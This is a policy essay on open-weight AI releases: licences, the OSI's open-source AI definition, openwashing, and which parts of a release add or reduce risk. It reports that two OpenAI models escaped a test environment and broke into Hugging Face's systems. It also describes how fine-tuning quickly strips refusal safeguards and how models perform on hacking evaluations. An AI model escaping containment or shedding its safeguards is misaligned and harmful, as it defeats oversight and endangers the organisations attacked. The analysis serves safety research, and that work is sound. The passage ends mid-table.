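When DeepSeek announced R1, its stated reason was that it had tried its own licence, but non-standard terms were harder for developers to understand. Alibaba's Qwen team said that more openness would speed up commercial use of its models. OpenAI advertised Apache 2.0 as a way to build products without copyleft duties or patent risk.

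Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents the new licence as part of a commitment to open source going back more than 20 years. In its launch message, Google also says it listened to what innovators needed, and mentions 400 million downloads of earlier Gemma models. Meta first gave up open weights and released a closed model, Muse Spark, as *Life After Llama* describes. It returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed the model as a step up from the "janky" Llama licences. Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay with the launch, and Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports his complaint that US restrictions benefit foreign laboratories.

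Most of these reasons are about winning users, and the timing fits that explanation. According to Hugging Face (2026), Chinese companies turned heavily to open releases after R1 went viral in January 2025. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent each released eight or nine times as many as before. Less than two weeks after R1 appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. In April 2025, Willison thought Llama's licence was becoming a liability because competing models were now good enough that people would choose between them by their licences.

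Competition explains why developers loosened their terms, but it does not fully explain why they chose MIT and Apache 2.0 instead of writing their own short permissive licences. DeepSeek's announcement suggests that they wanted texts that programmers and company lawyers already knew. The OSI's list probably helped to make those texts standard, although programmers were using both long before the first large language models. The OSAID can have had little influence on the choice, because Phi-2, Mixtral and Qwen2 all had permissive licences before the OSI published it.

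Companies also seem more willing to use an approved licence for models they don't expect to sell. Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a laptop. Google's Gemini, which shares its underlying research with Gemma 4, remains closed. Mistral put its revenue limit on the larger Devstral 2 and released the smaller one under plain Apache 2.0. DeepSeek is an exception, since it used the MIT licence even for its very large V4-Pro.

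Moonshot's licence for K3, like MongoDB's SSPL, is aimed at companies that offer the product as a service. A business that sells access to models needs Moonshot's agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to different hosts, and most charged the same price as Moonshot. The restriction does not seem to have deterred people. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026) reports that K3's popularity on Hugging Face rose quickly in its first month. Most people who download the model will never come near the threshold, so Moonshot lost little by departing from the OSI's rules.

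### What the licence counts show

RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) examined about 2.9 million models in May 2026. Almost 70% had no licence, slightly more than in the older count that White and colleagues cited. More than two-thirds of the rest had an OSI-approved licence. Apache 2.0 was about two and a half times as common as MIT, and the OpenRAIL family came third. RedMonk warns that some of the Apache labels are invalid because the developers built their models from Llama and had no right to change Llama's terms.

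Most of these models have almost no users. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), citing Hugging Face's summer study, reports that 1.5% of the site's model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads in the first seven months of 2026, so a count of popular models is more informative. MoClaw (2026), a company that sells AI tools, found that 490 of the 1,000 most downloaded models were under Apache 2.0, 198 were under MIT and 115 had no stated licence. Apache 2.0 and MIT therefore covered 69% of popular models, whereas all the approved licences together covered only a little over a fifth of the models in RedMonk's count.

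The main reason for this difference is that popular models usually have a licence at all. If the models without one are left out, Apache 2.0 and MIT cover

$$\frac{490+198}{1000-115} \approx 78\%$$

of the popular models, which is not far above RedMonk's two-thirds. Large Chinese models look similar. Hugging Face's summer study found fairly permissive licences on over 80% of those with more than 20 billion parameters, though "fairly permissive" need not mean approved by the OSI.

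Developers often attach these licences carelessly. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* cites a February 2026 audit in which 95.8% of models labelled as permissive lacked the licence text that the licence requires. Attribution reached the final application in only 5.75% of cases. Uploaders who pick "Apache 2.0" from a menu may be following a habit from software without thinking much about the OSI or its criteria.

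The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is more optimistic. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), it notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have an approved licence, and suggests that developers want to signal openness in ways that match the community's expectations. Some developers may want this, but a company that only wanted more customers could choose the same licence, so the figure doesn't show why developers chose these licences.

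### Who publishes the data and code

The OSAID's influence should be easier to see in the parts of a release that only the OSAID requires. Mozilla's survey of sixteen releases, nearly two years after the definition appeared, found little sign of it there. Over a longer period, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) studied weekly downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. It found that transparency about data was declining, and that open-weight models overtook fully open ones for the first time in 2025.

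A few developers do publish weights, training data and training code together. The table lists some examples from 2025.

| Model | Developer | Main support | Parameters in the largest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle | Philanthropy, the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA | 32 billion |
| Apertus | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Swiss public funding | 70 billion |
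| Marin | An open project led from Stanford University | Computing time from Google | 32 billion |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | The company itself | 3 billion |

Most of the money comes from governments, charities and companies that don't depend on selling the model, as it did for earlier projects. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) recounts that BigScience trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, and that EleutherAI worked with other groups on a publicly funded machine at Oak Ridge in the United States. It adds that Europe's national projects divided the available computing time so finely that none had enough for a frontier model.

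Fully open models can compete with open-weight models of their own size. Ai2 reported that its largest Olmo 3 reasoning model came close to Alibaba's Qwen3 32B after training on about a sixth as much text. But the most capable open-weight models are much bigger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as the fully open Apertus. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that leading open models reach the scores of the best closed ones two to five months later. The developers of these leading models, which include Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek, don't publish their training data.

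The gap in adoption is also large. By late 2026, people had built more than 170,000 models from Qwen. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) followed about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead. The lack of published data and training code evidently did not hold them back. Fully open models may still be very useful for research, but downloads understate this value because researchers need fewer copies than a company with thousands of customers.

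The OSAID did not create this group of developers. Pythia, Olmo and BLOOM existed before it, and the OSI used them to decide what should count as open-source AI, so at least some of the influence went from the models to the definition. Apertus came later, but its developers emphasised Swiss data protection and copyright law and the EU's transparency duties. Universities and public institutes also have an older reason to publish data and code, since other scientists want to check their results. The OSAID might help such projects explain to funders how they differ from Moonshot or Meta, though nobody has measured whether it does.

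NVIDIA has an unusual commercial interest in publishing Nemotron's training data, because anyone who uses that data to train a model needs chips. According to 华尔街见闻, Hugging Face's summer study treats models from NVIDIA and AMD partly as demonstrations of the companies' hardware. That commercial interest explains Nemotron's openness at least as well as the OSAID does.

### From "open source" to "open weight"

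Companies have changed their wording more than the contents of their releases. OpenAI introduced gpt-oss as a pair of "open-weight" models, even though "oss" usually stands for open-source software. Google calls Gemma 4 an "open" model. Moonshot called K2's licence a modified MIT licence, a name that benefited from the reputation of the OSI-approved original. K3's licence is more restrictive and further from the OSI's standards, but Moonshot describes the release more accurately. The licence no longer uses the MIT name, and Willison credits Moonshot with consistently describing the model as "open weight" in its own materials.

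In July 2026, while Washington was debating whether to restrict open models, scores of businesses publicly supported "open weights". The Open Source Initiative replied in September that it agreed about the benefits, but that only open-source AI gave people all four freedoms. A few years earlier, companies might well have run the same campaign for "open source AI", the term Zuckerberg used for Llama in a 2024 essay about Meta's strategy.

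The OSI can most plausibly claim credit for the shift to the term "open weight". A company can easily adopt the term, and doing so avoids the accusation of openwashing that the OSI and others had aimed at Meta. But there may be other reasons for the shift. The debate in Washington was about letting people download weights, so the campaign would probably have used the term anyway. "Open weight" is also a better description, and some developers used it before the OSAID existed.

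The change is far from complete. The headline of Nolan's article calls Muse Glimmer "open-weight", but its first sentence calls the models "open-source". Hugging Face still titles its regular surveys "State of Open Source", although most of the models in them would fail the OSAID. Tan and colleagues observe that laypeople who say "open source" AI usually mean open-weight AI. Mozilla explains that open weights are not open source, but then presents the ten software criteria, which do not mention training data, as "the OSI definition".

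Amanda Brock of OpenUK says in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) that Muse Glimmer has a "true open source licence" but is not fully open source, because Meta withheld the training data, code and other components. A buyer who hears only about the licence could easily misunderstand what Meta released.

### What audits of openwashing found

Audits of openwashing compare what developers call their models with what they publish. An early audit by Liesenfeld and colleagues assessed models on 13 components, including documentation and licensing. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) cites it as identifying a trend of systems branded as open source without real transparency. The audit gives a rough picture of the field before the OSAID.

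Gabriel Toscano of Duke University looked at the field again after the OSAID came out. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* reports Toscano's conclusion that people understood and applied openness inconsistently. In Toscano's sample, 28% of the models used Apache 2.0 or MIT, and more than half had an unknown licence. Toscano also found that custom licences with use restrictions were becoming more common, especially for flagship models. That was in October 2025, before Google and Meta switched, but K3 and Devstral 2 show that developers still use such licences.

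The OSI later made Toscano its Open Source AI Fellow, and Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026), dated 1 December, presents Toscano's second survey talk, "The State of Open Source AI in 2026". Repeated surveys are valuable because a single count cannot show whether a habit is new. They would need to record wording as well as licences and components, because a company can stop openwashing either by publishing the missing parts or by no longer calling the model open source. Moonshot's example suggests that the second way is much easier. An audit that counts only misleading labels could therefore show an improvement even if developers had released no more training code.

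### Do developers and users care about the definitions?

*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. The projects included volunteer groups, research institutes, startups and large technology companies. The interviews covered where outsiders could contribute, why people took part and who made the decisions.

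The developers' reasons included making AI more widely available, promoting open science, building up a regional industry and supporting languages that other models neglect. They also had commercial and technical motives. Linåker and colleagues do not list meeting an official definition among the main motives. This is only weak evidence that developers ignore definitions, because the interviews were about collaboration, and a developer who wants to promote open science may release exactly what the OSAID requires without mentioning the definition.

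Linåker and colleagues also found that projects usually limited early development to a selected group and let many more people contribute after release. They describe six areas of collaboration: models, data, software, evaluation, computing power and community. A project might welcome help with evaluation but not with data, for example. They conclude that openness is not uniform, which fits a graded scheme better than the OSI's single threshold. But they studied how people work together, while the OSI's definition concerns the rights and materials that people outside the project receive.

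Lee and colleagues studied users instead, collecting 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. They used software to sort the posts into topics, picked the relevant topics, and concentrated on the posts with the most comments. One researcher then read and coded 134 posts and 2,270 comments, and discussed the interpretation with the others.

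Some members, whom Lee and colleagues call purists, wanted to protect the established meaning of "open source" but disagreed about what it was. One group thought an open-source model must come with its weights, data and training code so that other people can rebuild it. Another compared weights to the icons in a program, which the software definition does not require a developer to supply. On that view, a developer could publish only the code for running a model and still call the model open source. The second group based this conclusion on the OSI's own software criteria, but the OSI would reject it.

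Other members cared mainly about what they could do with a model. One called the source of a language model "economically useless", since hardly anyone could afford to retrain it, and considered the weights far more valuable. Others said restrictive licences rarely affected them because their businesses would never reach the commercial limits. They worried that too much pedantry would discourage companies like Meta from releasing anything. Members said they used open models for privacy, reliability, cheap experiments and freedom from content filters.

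The forum's members are not typical of all users. The forum is named after Meta's model, so they may be more grateful to Meta than other programmers are, and choosing the most discussed posts probably over-represents arguments. Lee and colleagues do not say how many members were purists or pragmatists. Their data also ends on 30 January 2025, three months after the OSI published the OSAID and ten days after DeepSeek released R1, so it cannot show whether the definition or the later switch to standard licences changed anyone's mind.

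A broader survey of developers, however, supports the same conclusion. Mozilla found that developers' top reasons for choosing a model were cost and privacy. Of those surveyed, 79% used open models, but only 51% had put one into production, compared with 63% for closed models. The company that ran the survey blamed missing infrastructure for the gap. A company releasing a model would gain more of these developers as customers by making it easier to run than by publishing its training data.

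## Which parts of a release add risk, and which help to reduce it?

Developers mostly publish a model's weights and withhold its training data and code. The weights carry the best-documented risks. Publishing the data and code would help outsiders check the model, and there is much less evidence that doing so causes harm.

One way to judge a single part is to compare the risk with and without it while the rest of the release stays the same. If a developer has already published the weights, $W$, then publishing the training data, $D$, adds

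$$R(W + D) - R(W).$$

Releasing a model's training data can reduce risk, because people who can read the data may find a flaw in time to fix it. How much risk a release adds also depends on what else is public. Without the weights, a leading model's data and code are of little use to anyone who cannot afford to retrain it.

### Weights

In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's closed GPT-4o model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that OpenAI cannot do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI also cannot see how they use the model or ban any of them.

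Removing a model's safeguards takes very little further training. Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, have consistently undone the leading methods for making models refuse harmful requests or forget dangerous knowledge. Some researchers have designed methods to resist this, and often report that these methods withstand training on thousands of examples. When other researchers attacked them, even the best methods lasted only several hundred steps.

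People outside laboratories have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Some models have few safeguards to remove. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models' hacking skills. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI (also called Zhipu), refused none of the hacking and hazardous biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Better refusals would probably deter some casual users but would not stop a determined one for long.

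*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risk from the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning such models takes expertise and expensive hardware. Z.AI employees helped write the paper, and the company has an interest in this conclusion. But the paper acknowledges that a single professional team could remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. An ordinary user would then need only the hardware to run it, or a company willing to host it.

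The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) likewise concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. It adds that attackers can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, so publishing weights may also make other companies' products less safe. The report argues that developers should assess the risks before releasing weights, and that the usual tests for closed models are not enough because someone may fine-tune the model for harm.

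Few developers report such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported them before release. OpenAI fine-tuned it for harmful uses and reported that the resulting versions stayed below the company's threshold for high capability.

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking this as evidence of safety. The lack of such misuse is some evidence that the models of that time were safe, but much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which can do far more.

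### Why removing material before training lasts longer

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage, in which it processes an enormous amount of text. Safety training comes later and mostly teaches the model when not to use that knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites the view that safety training is a "wrapper" around the abilities underneath. If so, people can undo safety training quickly because they don't have to teach the model anything new.

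If the developer removes dangerous material before pretraining, the model has no hidden knowledge to uncover, so an attacker has to find suitable material and train the model on it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model trained on all the data, and the others on versions without documents related to biological weapons. The researchers then measured what the models had learned with a public test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to such weapons. The original test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model does not see the choices together.

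The strong filter removed documents with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. For one model, a second program reviewed the documents that the list had caught in the final stage and cleared nearly half of them, so the list alone must have removed many harmless biology documents. Even with this second check, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

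The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. The table compares the filtered models with ones that had circuit breaking instead, which is later safety training that disrupts how a model processes a chosen subject.

| Test | Filtered before training | Circuit breaking after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the removed subject | About chance on the harder version | Similar overall; slightly better on multiple choice |
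| After further training on unrelated text | Still ignorant of the subject | Protection soon fails |
| After further training on the subject | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | Fails more than ten times sooner |
| With a text containing the answer | Answers well | Mostly fails to answer |
| After further training, and with such a text | Answers well | Answers well |

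The two methods complement each other, and models with both did best in most tests, but no combination passed the last test in the table.

### The limits of filtering

Ten thousand steps is a large improvement, but it would still not be much of an obstacle. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power. The material and test questions they borrowed from earlier research had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably require more expertise. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, are less sure that the difficulty of obtaining this material would hold attackers back.

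The better-known limit of filtering is that someone can supply the missing knowledge when they use the model. When a question came with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, the filtered models found it. A model that can search the web might therefore find the knowledge it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the information needs the model less. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a long project in which the model would find, compare and apply hundreds of documents. Human experts search their own subjects better than beginners do, so a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also search it badly, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

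Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Specialised scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so a developer can remove most of its sources. A tendency to write abuse or comply with harmful requests requires no special knowledge, and filtering has not reliably prevented it. Hacking knowledge is also hard to filter, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The results for biology are therefore a poor guide to whether Moonshot's removal of hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro worked.

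It is also uncertain whether filtering works as well in much larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which filtering reduced knowledge of the removed subject more in larger models. But the largest of those models had 1.8 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 1,500 times as many. One attempt at filtering did not work in gpt-oss, which is also far larger.

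The same paper leaves open whether its results apply to models of proteins and genes. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Other researchers later improved some of its risky abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Nobody knows how capable an unfiltered Evo 2 would have been, so it is hard to say how much protection the filter still gave.

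Developers may be able to do more than filter dangerous material out of the training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, during pretraining. Their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much further training on medical text as a model with only filtered data to catch up with an unfiltered model. If this works in larger models, it would make an attacker's task considerably harder.

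Bengio and colleagues conclude that removing harmful examples before training can be ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added afterwards, though it may also affect useful abilities. The figure matches the main result of *Deep Ignorance* and probably comes from it, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

### What publishing the data adds

An auditor who has only a model's weights can test it on a dangerous subject with prompts and further training. If the model performs poorly, the auditor may not know whether it lacks the information or the tests failed to draw it out. An auditor who also has the training data can search it for the subject and see what the developer's data filter missed.

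Such checks would be useful now. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers said they filtered their data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they tested the result. Casper and colleagues say this makes it hard to work out why filtering succeeds in some models and fails in others.

However, a developer can show its training data to auditors without publishing it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers give auditors full access before a release. Researchers are also working on cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove how it trained a model while keeping the records private. Either approach would suit a hospital that cannot publish its patients' notes. The drawback of private audits is that the developer usually chooses the auditor, whereas anyone can examine public data, including critics the developer would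 not invite.

Ordinary training data adds little for an attacker who already has the weights, because most of it is unrelated to weapons and the model has already learned from it. The documents that a developer filtered out are much more sensitive. An attacker would need them to restore the missing knowledge, and they have already been separated from hundreds of millions of others. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, training data and filtering code, but withheld the removed documents as a precaution. Withholding them gives less protection when the filter and the original collection are both public.

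Publishing a filtered training set helps auditors and reveals little that would help someone build a weapon, while publishing the documents that were filtered out helps a few researchers and potentially attackers. The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) does not require developers to publish those documents, because they are not training data, but it does require them to publish the filtering code and a list of public sources.

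### Training code and documentation

Training code is most valuable to organisations that can afford to train a model. A rival can learn which methods worked and avoid repeating expensive failures. Someone who only wants to fine-tune published weights gains much less, because free tools for fine-tuning already exist.

The possible danger is therefore indirect. Good training code could help more companies build highly capable models, and some of those companies may be careless. This is plausible, but there is very little evidence on it. Bengio and colleagues note that sharing data, code, evaluation tools and documentation helps other people understand and adapt a model, but the risks they describe in the same chapter all come from access to the weights. This may mean that training code is fairly safe to publish, or only that few people have studied the question.

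Releasing the code that filters training data has a clearer benefit. Developers may not discover that a filter has failed until training is over, and may then have to start again. A smaller developer that can copy a proven filter avoids much of that risk and has less excuse for not filtering.

Documentation helps for similar reasons. Other developers can learn from the failed attempt at filtering in gpt-oss only because researchers reported it publicly. A detailed report of a model's dangerous abilities could show criminals which model to download, but they could find that out by trying a few models. Casper and colleagues conclude that managing the risks of open-weight models will require openness about research, methods and evaluations, "not just weights".

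Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for the Open Source Initiative, say in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that weights alone cannot ensure accountability when other critical components stay closed. The paper draws on a workshop with participants from several fields, who disagreed about whether openness is enough by itself or depends on how people govern and use what developers publish. The second view seems right for safety, because published data makes a model safer only if somebody examines the data and the developer acts on what they find.

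### How far behind open-weight models are

How much risk a release adds depends on what people can already do without it. In late 2026 the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates this gap for general ability and for hacking. The table lists these estimates alongside results from AISI and Raschka.

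| What the comparison covers | Source | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 64 days when its weights came out; 93 days on 3 December |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2, July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The lag has not shrunk steadily. By Raschka's measure, the largest Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when its weights came out, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, from December 2026, was 175 days behind. These comparisons leave out closed models that companies have built but not released.

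The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post with data from 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. This may be because open-weight models had seen more of the public questions during training. Outsiders could check this if developers published their training data.

The lag matters mainly for people whom closed providers would block, so how much risk an open-weight release adds depends partly on how well those providers stop misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. If closed providers stopped nobody, an open-weight model of the same ability would add almost no risk, and it adds more as their safeguards improve.

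Smith and colleagues cite work arguing that many harms come less from openness than from how available and capable AI is, because people also misuse popular closed models on a large scale. This is a fair reason not to blame open-weight models for every harm that AI makes possible. But a closed-model provider that discovers misuse can shut down the account and strengthen the safeguard, so the same harm may end sooner than it would with an open-weight model.

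### What a few months mean for hacking

AISI tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability in two ways. On 70 short tasks, the model did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had it attack simulated company networks. In one of these attacks, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so these attacks do not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

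The cost of running a model may matter as much as its skill. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did not get as far. For the price of one attempt with a closed model, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. When a new closed model is much better at hacking, defenders who have access to it can find and fix weaknesses before criminals can download something similar. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and another closed model, GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances AISI had seen. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match those advances. If the comparison in the US House committees' report is right, Zhipu's newest model had caught up with Mythos Preview by September,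 which gave defenders about five months.

Five months may be too short for organisations that are slow to update their software. Even careful users are exposed for a while, because a fix can become public before the update that contains it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers can shorten the delay between the two, which would also protect users from closed models and human attackers.

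Tse and colleagues recommend matching the amount of testing to a model's position relative to the closed frontier. Models ahead of it would need the most testing, and those well behind it only light checks. This saves effort on releases that add little risk, but because the closed frontier keeps moving, a model well behind it in two years may be more dangerous than anything available today. If closed providers block most attackers, such a model could add a great deal of risk while qualifying for the lightest checks.

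### Benefits for research and defence

Published weights also help people make AI safer. Some safety research requires looking inside a model, which a closed provider's programming interface does not allow. DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier, and AISI says that some of its work depends on access to weights. Outsiders can also modify a model as an attacker would, to learn how bad the worst case is. Bengio and colleagues think that someone is more likely to find a model's flaws if more people examine it, though this is not guaranteed.

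Running a model privately also helps defenders. A hospital's security team could use one to look for holes in its network without telling an outside company where they are, and nobody could withdraw the model during an attack. The low prices that help attackers also help defenders, who usually have many more systems to check than staff.

These benefits are hard to weigh against the harms, partly because they affect different people. Open-weight image models help researchers and businesses, but other people use them to depict the abuse of children, who bear the harm. The attacks that a defender's model prevented are also hard to count.

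Bengio and colleagues conclude that for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", the benefits of publishing the weights may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. Tse and colleagues cite this conclusion without the condition about capability, although their framework concerns models at or near the frontier. The condition matters because it clearly covers a small model that summarises medical notes, but not one that can turn a browser's security fixes into attacks. Publishing the second model's weights might still be justified, but its developer would need evidence about that model's benefits and harms.

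Developers can also publish less than their full model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that closed developers could offer the public a filtered version and give the full one only to trusted users. An open-weight developer could similarly publish the filtered weights and host the full model for vetted biologists or security teams. Most users would lose little, but the vetted users would depend on the developer for the full model and so lose the privacy and independence that make open weights attractive to defenders.

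## Do the definitions push developers toward more hazardous releases?

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) requires that people be able to use a system without asking for permission, so a developer that publishes a filtered model and keeps the full one for vetted biologists cannot call the full one open source. The definition conflicts with one of the main ways of sharing a dangerous model cautiously. But this makes releases more hazardous only if developers drop the vetting so that they can call the model open source, and there is little evidence that any leading developer has done so.

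For a definition to affect risk, it has to change what a developer releases, and the new release has to be more or less dangerous than the one the developer would otherwise have chosen. If $q$ is the probability that the definition changes the decision, its expected effect on risk is

$$q \times \big[R(\text{release with the definition}) - R(\text{release without it})\big].$$

A clause that looks alarming has almost no effect if $q$ is close to zero, though even a small $q$ can matter if the model is dangerous enough. The table lists the main ways the definitions might change a release.

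| Feature of the definitions | What it might lead a developer to do | Possible effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may use the system without permission | Drop vetting and identity checks | Higher |
| A release either passes or fails | Publish everything at once, because earlier stages earn no credit | Higher |
| No test of capability | Treat a dangerous model like a harmless one | Higher |
| The name "open source" requires public weights | Publish weights instead of hosting the model | Higher |
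| No bans on harmful uses | Choose the MIT licence over one that restricts use | Higher, if bans deter anyone |
| Code and data information | Disclose how it trained the model and filtered the data | Lower, if auditors look |
| Opaque releases do not qualify | Disclose more, or stop using the name | Lower, or none |
| Developers may filter their data | Remove dangerous material before training | Lower |

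### Vetted access and the four freedoms

Özcan and colleagues propose verified-access programmes for frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but would be useful to science. Only researchers with suitable credentials could download the weights, and they would have to keep the weights secure. UK Biobank already shares medical data in a similar way. For people who don't need the weights, a developer could provide a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can experiment with the model but not copy it.

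Neither arrangement could satisfy the OSAID. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) expects a developer to state that the weights are "freely available to all", so giving them to twenty laboratories under the MIT licence would not be enough. Even without the words about permission, the definition would conflict with vetting because it also guarantees the freedom to share. Vetting works only if the people who pass it cannot give copies to people who haven't.

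A developer that vets its users gives up the "open source" label but loses little else. In the EU, a model dangerous enough to need vetting would probably count as having systemic risk, so its developer would not get the open-source exemption even if it published everything. China's draft export rules could give a developer a real reason to publish, but that incentive comes from how the draft treats open releases, not from the OSI's definition.

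Vetting can also shut out people who need a model for defence. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face investigated the breach with Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2, after safeguards on leading US models prevented those models from helping. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* cites the incident to argue that closed models' safeguards can create security problems. A vetting programme might have approved Hugging Face in advance, but a smaller victim may not think of applying until after an attack.

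### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on 14 August 2026. According to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the two models share a base model, and all the improvement came from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The card says that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Its score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.AI deliberately trained the model to find flaws but did not intend it to become so much better at exploiting them.

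Z.AI delayed the weights by two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. SiliconANGLE reported at launch that the model was already available through Z.AI's subscription service for programmers, but eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that the company kept the sensitive hacking functions for the vetted partners. eWeek also quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying its weights on safety grounds before.

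IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.AI announced the GLM-5.3 weights on the evening of 28 August and said it had carried out two extra weeks of safety evaluation. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the weights to 25 August, which would mean that Z.AI published them before the two weeks ended. However, 25 August may be when Z.AI uploaded the files, not when it made them public.

SiliconANGLE had reported that Z.AI planned to use an open-source licence, and GLM-5.2 was under the MIT licence. For GLM-5.3, Z.AI kept most of the MIT text but added a condition, which *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes in full. A company that sells access to the model for running or fine-tuning it must pass a Z.AI security review before any commercial use if the company and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over twelve months. Z.AI decides, within reason, what the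 review covers. A company that builds the model into its own product, or only passes requests to someone else's server, doesn't need a review.

The table shows how each stage compares with the OSAID. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Open source under the OSAID? |
|---|---|---|
| Partner programme | Security partners that Z.AI selects | No; users need permission and do not get the weights |
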